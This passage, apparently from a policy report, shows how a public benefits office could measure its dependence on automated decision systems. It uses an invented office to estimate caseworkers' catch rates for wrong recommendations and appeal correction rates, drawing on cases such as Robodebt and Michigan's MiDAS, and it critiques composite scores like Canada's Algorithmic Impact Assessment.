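| As they are now | 25% | 1% | 1.65 | 1.50 | 3.0% | 717 |
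| Less cautious | 55% | 6.4% | 1.65 | 0.70 | 10.4% | About 960 |
| Better at spotting errors | 40% | 0.3% | 2.49 | 1.50 | 3.6% | About 530 |

Without checks, 833 decisions in 10,000 would be wrong, and the current checks prevent only about one in seven of these errors. Telling caseworkers to override more often would lead to more wrong decisions, because sound recommendations are far more common than wrong ones and the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra errors caught. Given how well caseworkers can currently tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, their threshold for overriding is already close to the one that produces the fewest wrong decisions. To reduce errors further, they would have to become better at recognising them, which would hardly change the override rate.

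This comparison counts every wrong decision equally. An office might reasonably consider it worse to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't, and so accept more false alarms on recommended refusals. It should therefore report results separately for recommended approvals and recommended refusals. If the 50 errors caught were 35 out of 100 wrong approvals and 15 out of 100 wrong refusals, the caseworkers would be better at preventing wrong payments than at protecting claimants who qualify.

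### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated advice. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. A seeded-error test of recommendations mainly measures the first effect. To measure the second, the hypothetical office would have to include in the test some fraudulent claims that its model had failed to flag.

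Outside the laboratory, police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. The officers were supposed to oversee the system, and no rule obliged them to follow it.

Results from controlled experiments with public officials are less uniform. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave reasons to doubt it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, produced the same result and also tested "selective adherence", meaning following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants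 did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers again found no extra deference to the algorithm, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might wear off, and a single good test result would not stay valid for long.

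The experiments compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from a person, so these findings don't show that officials check algorithms well. People may accept both kinds of advice too easily. A caseworker who would defer to a senior colleague's mistaken note may defer equally to an algorithm's mistaken recommendation, and the claimant would lose money in either case. A seeded-error test avoids this problem because it compares decisions with the right answer.

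An office can also design its test to detect selective adherence. The invented office could put the same wrong refusal in two files that differ only in details suggesting the claimant's background, and give them to different caseworkers. With 100 errors in each group, it could detect only differences in catch rate of roughly 12 percentage points or more. A smaller difference could still affect many people, but to detect one the office would need to combine several years of tests. Evidence from American courts suggests that selective adherence is a real risk. Green cites studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

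*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI system performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better alone, but adding people tended to worsen results when the AI was better alone. An office can find out which applies by comparing error rates on the same claims for the system alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers using the system.

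*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) applies the same concern to fraud investigation in American federal agencies. It argues that examiners may rely too much on a risk score or be drawn to familiar patterns of fraud, and that both are predictable when people decide under pressure. It therefore recommends that pilots and audits examine how people use a tool as well as whether the underlying model is accurate. The article offers no new measurements, but it addresses a real gap, since an auditor who tests only the model learns nothing about the catch rate.

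### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people lack the abilities these policies depend on. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. An authority can satisfy the first group by having someone approve whatever the system produces. The second group relies on officials to override the system in the right cases, but Green cites experiments in which people often discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice.

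None of the policies in the third group defines "meaningful" precisely, although the group looks stronger than the others. Green finds three recurring requirements: officials should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. He argues that the ability to override rarely improves decisions because people tend to do it in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and studies have found that showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. The third requirement is hard to meet because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Even people who don't simply defer to the algorithm give more weight to whatever it emphasises, often without realising it.

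Green also argues that these policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the technology companies blamed the people operating the system. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to introduce it.

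Some of the best evidence that officials do check the outputs comes from Allegheny County, where a fault that displayed wrong child protection scores for some families amounted to an accidental seeded-error test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this study as an exception. In a later study of the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

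The disagreement depends partly on what officials have to check. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can look up the answer at the time of the decision, and the algorithm may well predict better than the judge. A benefits caseworker, however, can often open a payslip and see that the system has misread it. People should be better at this kind of check if they have time and access to the document. But benefits decisions also include predictions and judgments, such as how an illness will limit someone's ability to work, and Green's doubts apply more directly to those.

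It can also be hard to tell which overrides are mistakes. Researchers often score a judge's decision against one outcome, such as new arrests, but the law may require the judge to consider other factors, including the effect of detention on a family. An override that looks harmful when judged only by new arrests may be right when those factors are included. Green accepts that risk scores omit such factors, but doubts that people can reliably balance them against the score once they have seen it. A seeded-error test therefore needs to use only cases in which experienced reviewers agree on the answer, so it reveals little about how officials handle the cases where discretion matters most.

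Green considers it an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved, and he finds it promising to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency should show that people can oversee the system and that their decisions improve with it, first in laboratory studies with members of the public and then with practitioners. It should publish its case and submit it for democratic approval, then keep monitoring the system after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. If an authority considers a system unsafe without frequent overrides, Green thinks it should improve the system or stop using it.

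The invented office adopted its system without any such evidence, and its test now gives Green some support. Its caseworkers let three-quarters of the seeded errors through, and more overrides would not help. Recording a view first might help, but the office has time to do this for only about 133 claims a month. It could reserve this step for the kinds of claim in which caseworkers missed the most errors, such as recommended refusals that depend on medical evidence. For most other claims, a wrong recommendation that the caseworker misses will reach the claimant, who may be the first to recognise the mistake.

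## Measuring whether affected people can get wrong results corrected

If the invented benefits office wrongly refuses a claim and the caseworker misses the mistake, the refusal usually stands unless the claimant challenges it. The correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions against people that are put right by a complaint, review or appeal. An authority can count the corrected decisions, but to calculate the rate it also needs the total number of wrong decisions, which appeal statistics do not include.

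### Why appeal figures do not show how many decisions are wrong

The invented office refuses 24,000 people each year. Of these, 1,200 (5%) appeal, and 480 of the appeals (40%) succeed. These figures do not show how many refusals were mistakes, because the people who appeal are not a random selection of the people refused. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the low appeal rate that nearly everyone accepts the decision and that at most 1,200 refusals were mistakes. It would also be wrong to apply the 40% success rate to every refusal and conclude that 9,600 were mistakes.

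People who know they qualify have more reason to appeal than people who applied with little hope of qualifying, so the success rate of appeals tends to be higher than the error rate. But illness or a confusing letter may stop people from appealing even when they would win, so the number of successful appeals can be far below the number of mistakes.

A little algebra shows how the two rates come apart. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, *r* the share of rightly refused people who appeal, and *v* the share of wrongly refused appellants who win. If nobody wins an appeal against a correct refusal, then:

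success rate = (*e* × *a* × *v*) ÷ [*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*]

correction rate = *a* × *v*

The success rate depends on *r*, which has nothing to do with correcting mistakes. If a campaign persuaded another 600 rightly refused people to appeal, the invented office's success rate would fall from 40% to 27%, although it would have corrected exactly the same mistakes as before. Offices with identical appeal statistics can also have very different correction rates:

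| Office (all invented) | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Wrong refusals | Correction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An office that makes few mistakes | 1,200 | 480 | 40% | 600 | 80% |
| The benefits office | 1,200 | 480 | 40% | 4,320 | 11% |
| An office that makes many mistakes | 1,200 | 480 | 40% | 9,600 | 5% |

Reports on Michigan's unemployment agency may have confused the share of appeals the agency lost with its error rate. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency's automated system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gave the system's error rate as 92% and said that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. Because the two percentages add up to 100, the 92% may be the share of appeals the agency lost. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit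 over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that an initial state review of the cases themselves found an error rate of 93%. The two figures are close because almost every accusation was wrong, whether or not the person appealed. In an office where most refusals are sound, using the share of lost appeals as the error rate could be badly misleading.

Appeal figures still have some use. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. A low rate is much harder to interpret. France's public ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, receives few complaints about algorithms, according to its report *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). People tend to complain about the outcome, because they cannot see the process behind it or even that software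 was involved.

### Deciding a random sample afresh

To find out how many decisions are wrong, an authority has to draw a random sample, whether or not anyone complained, and decide those cases again. In the invented office, experienced reviewers decide 400 refusals afresh and find that 72, or 18%, were wrong. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

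An error rate of 18% across 24,000 refusals means 4,320 wrong refusals a year, with a plausible range of about 3,400 to 5,200. The 480 successful appeals therefore corrected about 11% of them (480 ÷ 4,320), though given the sampling error the rate could be from 9% to 14%. On the central estimate, 3,840 people a year go without a benefit they are entitled to and never get the decision changed.

The sample has to come from refusals as the office first issued them, including those it later overturned, because leaving those out would make the office look more accurate than it was. Reviewers should not see the system's recommendation or the caseworker's reasons, and the office should mix in some approved claims so that reviewers cannot assume every file ended in a refusal. A second reviewer can independently decide some of the files. If the two often disagree, the rules leave room for judgment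 and the 18% is less certain than its margin of error indicates.

Reviewers also need to contact the claimants. Suppose that 50 of the 72 mistakes were visible in the file, and the other 22 were found only when a reviewer telephoned the claimant and learned, for example, that a lodger had moved out. A review of the files alone would have found an error rate of 12.5% instead of 18%. The office should decide in advance how to count a refusal that was reasonable on the evidence it had. The mistake is the office's if it never asked about the lodger, but not if the claimant ignored two clear requests for information.

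Last year's refusals make the best sample because most of the appeals will have finished. But people who were wrongly refused go without money while the office waits. An office that finds this unacceptable can decide recent refusals afresh, pay people at once, and use the number of successful appeals from the year before. Either way, it has to pay everyone found to have been wrongly refused. Appeals would have corrected about 8 of the 72 wrongful refusals, so the office would correct the other 64 as a result of the study.

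The 400 files take an hour each, or about 33 hours a month if the office spreads them over a year. Its caseworkers also spend 75 hours a month practising without the system, so the total slightly exceeds the office's 100 spare hours a month, before counting any telephone calls. The work also requires people who can decide a claim unaided, so an office that has lost them needs outside help to measure its own mistakes.

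### Following the wrong refusals

The office can also use the 72 wrong refusals to find where correction fails. It follows each one from the first letter to the final payment, using its own records and a short interview with the claimant.

| Stage | Measure | Source of data | Invented office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The office tells the person | Share of decisions that reach the person | Returned post, unread online messages, interviews | 68 of 72 |
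| The person learns that a system was involved | Share who know this | Decision letters, interviews | 9 of 72 |
| The person gets usable reasons | Share who can say what evidence would change the result | Interviews with the letter in hand | 27 of 72 |
| The person files in time | Share who appeal before the deadline | Appeal register, including late appeals | 10 of 72 |
| A reviewer looks afresh | Share of appeals in which the reviewer examined the evidence | Appeal files, document logs | 9 of 10 |
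| The person wins | Share of wrongly refused appellants who win | Fresh decisions on a sample of lost appeals | 8 of 10 |
| The office repays the person | Share paid in full, and days from refusal to payment | Payment records | 8 of 8 |
| The office fixes the fault for others | Share of successful appeals that lead to a search for similar cases | Fault log, records of reopened cases | 1 of 8 |

The stages do not form a strict sequence, since people can appeal without knowing that software was involved. But in this office, most of the people who drop out do so before filing an appeal, so faster hearings would help only the 10 people who appealed and not the other 62.

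With only 72 cases, the figures are rough. The share who appeal in time could be as low as 8% or as high as 24%, and the later rows are based on even fewer people. The office can improve those rows by using all 1,200 appeals. If the table is right, about 600 of these came from wrongly refused people, of whom 120 lost. The office could test that estimate by having a sample of the 720 lost appeals decided afresh. An appeal body's own records can't be used for this, because every loss is recorded there as a correct refusal.

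Three well-known scandals show how much damage one failed stage can do:

| Scandal | Software | People affected | Where correction failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan unemployment fraud, 2013–2015 | Programmed rules | About 40,000 wrongly accused | Poor notice made people miss the appeal deadline |
| Dutch childcare benefits, until 2019 | A self-learning model chose whom to check, and a strict legal rule set the repayment | About 26,000 parents, on early estimates | Judges applied the same rule as the tax authority |
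| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2020 | A simple averaging rule | 433,000 | The department did not apply tribunal rulings to other people |

Only the Dutch authorities used AI in the sense of a model that learns from data, so an audit limited to machine learning would have missed the other two systems.

### Notice and reasons

MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had committed fraud. It compared records using programmed rules, although Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, cites a news headline that blamed "faulty AI". People lost their benefits and had wages or tax refunds seized, and some lost their homes. When lawyers began to contest the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

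According to Open Minds, the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, so many of the accused could not appeal in time. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the agency also had to explain its accusations better. In a later settlement, the state agreed to safeguards meant to ensure that claimants learn of an accusation and have time to respond. A register of appeals from those years would have shown few timely appeals, which readers could have mistaken for acceptance of the agency's decisions.

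The invented office has a similar gap. When its fraud model puts a claim on hold, the office sends the claimant no letter, so the claimant knows only that the money has not come.

Knowing that software was involved can help people work out what to question. In 2021 a French pupil had all her choices rejected through Affelnet, the system that allocates places in upper secondary schools. Her parents, who knew her grades were good, asked for the data behind the decision and found that the system had recorded her school assessments as 0.000. The education authority then corrected the error. A committee was supposed to assist with these decisions, but the Defender of Rights found no sign that it had looked at the figure and concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic.

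The ombudsman had received only one such case about the procedure but warned against treating it as isolated. The error was also unusually easy to spot. If the system had recorded a slightly lower average instead of a zero, the parents would probably have accepted the result.

Reasons are usable if they tell a person what to dispute. Landau and colleagues want a notice to explain how the agency reached the decision and what the person must present to contest it. Australian debt calculations failed this test even before Robodebt, according to Terry Carney's chapter in *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023). The printouts were full of acronyms because they were designed for staff, and even tribunal members needed time to decipher them. Carney contrasts this with a Swedish student benefit, where case officers explained the calculation and let people correct inaccurate information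 immediately.

An office can test its letters cheaply by giving a real one, with the name removed, to 20 people outside the office and asking what they would send in to change the result. In the invented office, only 27 of the 72 claimants could answer that question about their own letter.

Publishing a system's code can help organisations that act for many claimants, but it does not solve this problem for most claimants themselves. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a subsidy. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini's 2026 comparison of national laws, describes the ruling as part of a wider movement towards explanations that people can understand and verify. It also warns that disclosing everything can overwhelm people with technical material.

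### Filing and review

People on low incomes find it especially hard to file an appeal. Landau and colleagues mention the cost of lawyers, the shortage of free legal help, burdensome paperwork, and time away from work or caring for relatives. An authority that has decided a set of refused claims again should therefore compare appeal rates across the groups of claimants in that set. If two groups were wrongly refused equally often but one appealed half as often, the procedure is probably harder for the group that appealed less. The authority should also count late appeals separately, because rejecting many of them may indicate a problem with its letters.

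A person who does appeal needs a reviewer who looks at more than the original output. Landau and colleagues rightly want agencies to be able to reproduce a contested decision, with records of which version of the system made it. Reproducing the decision shows the reviewer what happened, but not whether the result was right. If the system took a claimant's pay from the wrong line of a payslip, running it again with the same figure will return the same refusal. According to Carney, internal reviewers in Australia had little time and often focused on basic matters, such as whether the claimant had a partner, so they could miss less obvious errors.

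The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that people may be unable to get a wrong result corrected even when they can appeal to an independent judge. The tax authority's self-learning model only chose which applications officials should check. The devastating repayments came from a strict reading of the law, under which parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Parents could lose in court because judges applied the same reading as the tax authority, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld it until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the Dutch parliament's inquiry report, criticised the courts as well as the government. Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised more.

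The affair also shows a limit of random re-decision. Reviewers who had applied the strict reading to a sample of Dutch cases would have found most of the repayment demands correct. An authority therefore needs a lawyer from outside the service to check the rules its reviewers apply, especially any rule that turns small omissions into very large debts.

### Repayment

Winning a case helps less if the money arrives years later. In Michigan, about 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. The state had already repaid some lost benefits, and the settlement was for further harm. Many of the 40,000 people wrongly accused could not share in it. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 people were on the list of eligible claimants, because a court ruling had limited the case to people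 whose property the state first seized on or after 9 March 2015.

People affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme have waited even longer. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government refunded or cancelled debts, and a class action added about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not start until mid-2028, eight years after the scheme ended.

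Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive this compensation. People who could not cope with the original debt notice may have missed this deadline too. An authority that already knows whom it harmed and how to pay them can avoid this problem by paying without an application. It should also measure the delay in payment from the wrong decision, not from the successful appeal, because the person has been without the money since that decision.

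### Fixing the fault for others

Robodebt used simple arithmetic. The department took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared it with what people had declared. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits while earning nothing. If the employer's record covered the whole year, averaging would show A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that people then had to disprove the figure. If they did not, the department raised a debt and usually added a 10% fee.

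Some people did win at Australia's administrative tribunal, whose first level made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it between 2016 and 2022. In March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, held that the method was unlawful. The department found no grounds to challenge his decision, but it continued averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not learn of them. In May 2018 the department received a recommendation not to contest one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

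The scheme continued until June 2020, 39 months after Carney's decision. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews of people's payments before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore took place when, according to the Robodebt royal commission, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent. Carney calculates that external review corrected only 0.05% of the debts. Individual appeals could correct every debt that was challenged and still leave almost everyone else with an unlawful debt.

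Australia's replacement tribunal must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, a judge, believed that these rules would have forced a decision on the issue by March 2017, though he acknowledged that a department could avoid a ruling by settling the case. Without waiting for a tribunal, an authority can record the cause of each successful appeal, the date it corrected the rule or software, and how many earlier cases with the same fault it reopened. Two useful measures are the number of days between the first successful appeal and the correction, and the number of people who received the same wrong result during that time.

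### Rights to explanation and human review

EU law gives people several rights that could help at these stages, depending on how automated the decision was. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can also obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Public authorities usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automation, and the GDPR leaves that law to provide suitable safeguards. France's law allows people to obtain human intervention when they appeal.

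In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice clarified what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the credit agency claimed its method was a trade secret, a court or data protection authority would have to see the disputed information and weigh her interests against the agency's.

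An explanation of this kind could help a claimant find an error. A letter might state that the system had used a monthly income of €1,900 and would have recommended approval if the figure were below €1,700. She could then see from her payslip that €1,900 was her pay before tax. However, a caseworker decides each claim in the invented office, so the ruling would apply only if caseworkers relied on the recommendation heavily enough to meet the SCHUFA test.

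The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty by giving people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, even when an official made the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, benefits claimants probably cannot rely on it until the postponed rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. The Defender of Rights notes that the Act requires "meaningful" explanations without defining the word.

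French law requires even a partly automated decision to mention that an algorithm contributed. On request, the authority must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted them in that person's case, and what operations it carried out. The Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, reports that most of these duties carry no penalty, although a court can invalidate a decision that lacks the required mention. Staff may also fail to recognise a request that does not cite the relevant article of the law. The ombudsman recommends a full right to explanation for every wholly or partly automated decision. An authority can check whether the existing rights work by counting the letters that carry the mention, the requests it receives, and the replies that enabled someone to correct a fact. These counts matter because a legal right may go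 unused. Ferrari Zumbini knows of no case in China in which a citizen has used the formal right there to obtain information in court about a public authority's algorithm.

Canada's rule is broader but vague about results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive required departments to give clients "any applicable recourse options" and, for higher-impact systems, to explain each denial of a benefit. It did not create an appeal route where none existed, so it would not have helped the claimants whom the invented fraud model puts on hold. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft added that recourse must be "timely, effective, and easy to access". An auditor can check whether clause 6.4.1 of the directive now in force includes these words. The draft set no thresholds, but a department could judge timeliness by the days from refusal to payment, ease of access by the share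 of wrongly refused people who seek recourse, and effectiveness by the correction rate.

All these rights require the affected person to act. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that the state and its suppliers, not individual members of the public, should be responsible for recognising and challenging harmful systems. The invented office could use its sample to take on that responsibility. Suppose that 30 of the 72 wrong refusals in the sample came from the same misreading of payslips. That would be 7.5% of all refusals, or about 1,800 people a year. If the office searched its records for that fault and paid everyone affected, it would reach about 1,600 people whom appeals had missed, and its correction rate would rise from 11% to about 48% without any more appeals.

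## Combining the results into an assessment

The invented benefits office has three main results. Without the system, its caseworkers could decide 26% of the claims that arrive. With it, they catch 25% of the wrong recommendations, and appeals correct 11% of the wrong refusals. To assess its dependence, the office could report these figures separately as a profile, average them, or let the weakest one decide the overall rating.

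### Averages and weakest results

The average of the three results is 21%. If the office hired 57 more caseworkers, enough to decide every claim by hand, but its staff checked recommendations no better than they do now, the average would rise to 45%. Someone wrongly refused would still be no more likely to get the decision changed. The office could instead raise the correction rate to 48% by searching its records for the payslip fault it found in its sample of refusals.

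| The invented office | Manual capacity | Errors caught | Errors corrected | Average | Weakest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 26% | 25% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| After hiring 57 caseworkers | 100% | 25% | 11% | 45% | 11% |
| After searching for the payslip fault | 26% | 25% | 48% | 33% | 25% |

A manager who wanted the highest average would hire, and one who wanted to raise the weakest result would search for the fault. Country rankings have the same general problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that a surplus on one indicator can offset a deficit on another, and that the total may disguise serious failings. It also says that even equal weights are value judgements. If the office gave manual capacity 20% of the weight, checking 30% and correction 50%, hiring would give a score of 33% and the payslip search 37%, so the search would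 now give the higher average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes the cube root, reduces the offsetting but doesn't remove it. Hiring would still raise the score from 19% to 30%.

A score that counts checklist items implicitly gives more weight to topics with more items. The EDPS checklist for EU institutions has about 40 items and no scoring. Only one item covers accessible appeals, and only one covers testing staff without the system. An institution that counted its ticks could therefore score above 90% while failing on both.

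Under a weakest-result rule, a good result in one area cannot offset a bad one in another. American federal agencies use such a rule for information security under the FIPS 199 standard. NIST (2006), the US standards institute, explains that agencies rate each system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating for the whole system, according to a guide from Clayton State University.

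The rule works better with ratings than with raw percentages. A correction rate of 50% and a manual capacity of 50% are not equally good or bad, so the office would first have to decide what counts as acceptable for each. Under the rule, improving any result other than the weakest also leaves the overall rating unchanged. The 57 new caseworkers would allow the office to get through a long outage, but they would not raise its rating.

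A profile avoids both problems but takes longer to read. England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, has replaced its single overall grade with separate grades for areas such as achievement and inclusion. It reports safeguarding only as "met" or "not met", so good teaching cannot make up for a failure to keep children safe. The invented office could likewise report its three results with their margins of error and add a yes-or-no line on whether every action against a claimant is open to appeal. The answer is currently no, because nobody can appeal against a fraud hold.

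Some results can be meaningfully combined. Suppose the system recommends refusing 100 people who qualify. If caseworkers catch these errors as often as others, they stop 25. Appeals then correct about 8 of the remaining 75, which leaves 67 people without their money. This assumes that the errors caseworkers miss are as easy to overturn on appeal as other errors. The calculation leaves out manual capacity because that concerns what happens without the system.

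The OECD handbook acknowledges that one number is easier to understand than many and can attract attention to a neglected subject. That helps a minister who has 50 offices to compare. But the minister could use a list of the offices that fall below an agreed limit on any measure, backed by their profiles, instead of an average.

### Canada's scoring tool

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a composite score, before they put an automated decision system into production. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. Of the risk points, up to 55 come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about effects on people, and up to 8 from the one question about the type of decision.

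The department divides its risk score by 169 to get a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it first takes 15% off the risk score. For a hypothetical system with a raw score of 95:

without the deduction: 95 ÷ 169 = 56%, or Level III

with the deduction: (95 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 48%, or Level II

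Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full 15%. A single mitigation point can therefore lower the level of any system with a raw score between 86 and 99. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a legal study that compares several such tools, criticises the 80% threshold and the 15% deduction for having no evidence behind them.

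The level determines which safeguards a system needs. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, a Level III system needed approval from the head of the department and a human to make the final decision, while a Level II system needed neither. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk framework for Canadian organisations, still lists human decision authority as a requirement for Levels III and IV, although its count of 48 questions suggests that it may describe an older version of the tool. A department could in principle add the safeguards required at Level III, cross the 80% mark in a new assessment and drop to a level that no longer requires some of them.

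Departments that do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it means that an unknown risk is scored as the lowest possible risk. If the department with the raw score of 95 did not know the answers to questions worth 12 of those points, it would report 83, or 49%, and reach Level II without any mitigation. An authority measuring dependence should instead record an unknown result as unknown and set a deadline for measuring it. The invented office knew neither its catch rate nor its correction rate before its tests, and scoring both as harmless would have removed its reason to measure them.

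The tool also relies on departments to assess themselves. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), Treasury Board officials said they set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. They acknowledged that assessments varied in quality. IT departments had often completed the early ones without legal or social expertise, and assessments improved when people from several disciplines took part.

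The Algorithmic Impact Assessment measures a system's impact, not a department's dependence on it, so a system can score low even if the department could not manage without it. The employment insurance workload model, for example, has no continuity plan. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model a raw score of 30 and place it at Level I, which requires neither peer review nor human involvement in decisions.

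The assessment is also weak on the harm caused by waiting. *Is This Not Enough?* compared the immigration department's assessment of its visa triage system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants described delay and uncertainty as serious harms in themselves, and the researchers concluded that the assessment, which consists largely of predefined answers, did not adequately capture them. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, but the finding matters for measuring dependence because an outage would harm people mainly through delay.

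An authority can still use an impact level to decide how much dependence to tolerate. The more damage a wrong or late decision would do, the stricter the limits should be.

### Setting triggers

A result is more useful if the authority has decided beforehand what it will do about a bad one. A trigger names a limit and the action that follows when a result crosses it. The invented office might choose these:

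| Measure (invented office) | Latest result | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time without the system until 5,000 claims are waiting | 20 days | Under 30 days | Arrange to borrow 20 caseworkers, and write rules for simple claims |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 25% | Under 40% | Have caseworkers record their own view first on refusals that turn on medical evidence |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 11% | Under 40% | Search for other claims with the same faults and pay those people |
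| Wrong recommendations among the 100 claims decided unaided each month | About 8 | 14 or more | Investigate the system, and question the supplier |
| Actions against claimants with no route of appeal | 1 | Any | Notify the claimant and create a route |

The 30-day limit corresponds to a manual capacity of 50%. Managers have to choose that figure and the two 40% limits by considering the legal deadlines, the harm to claimants and the cost of acting, because statistics can't determine them. They should publish their reasons.

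The limit of 14 wrong recommendations has a statistical basis. An office whose system was wrong on 5% of claims could investigate at 10, but the seeded-error test suggests that this system is wrong on about 8%. At that rate, 10 or more wrong recommendations would occur by chance in about one month in three, and 14 or more only about once in two years.

Sampling error complicates borderline results. If the next seeded-error test gave a catch rate of 37%, with a margin of error of 6 points, the true rate could be above or below 40%. The office should decide in advance how to treat such a result. Acting on it seems better, because an unnecessary response takes some staff time, while failing to respond when needed leaves claimants with wrong decisions.

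Each trigger also needs a person with the power to act on it. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. This power would be hard to use in the invented office, because switching the system off creates a backlog within days. An office in that position should at least refuse to extend the system to another benefit until it has more manual capacity or a better catch rate.

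### How often to repeat each measure

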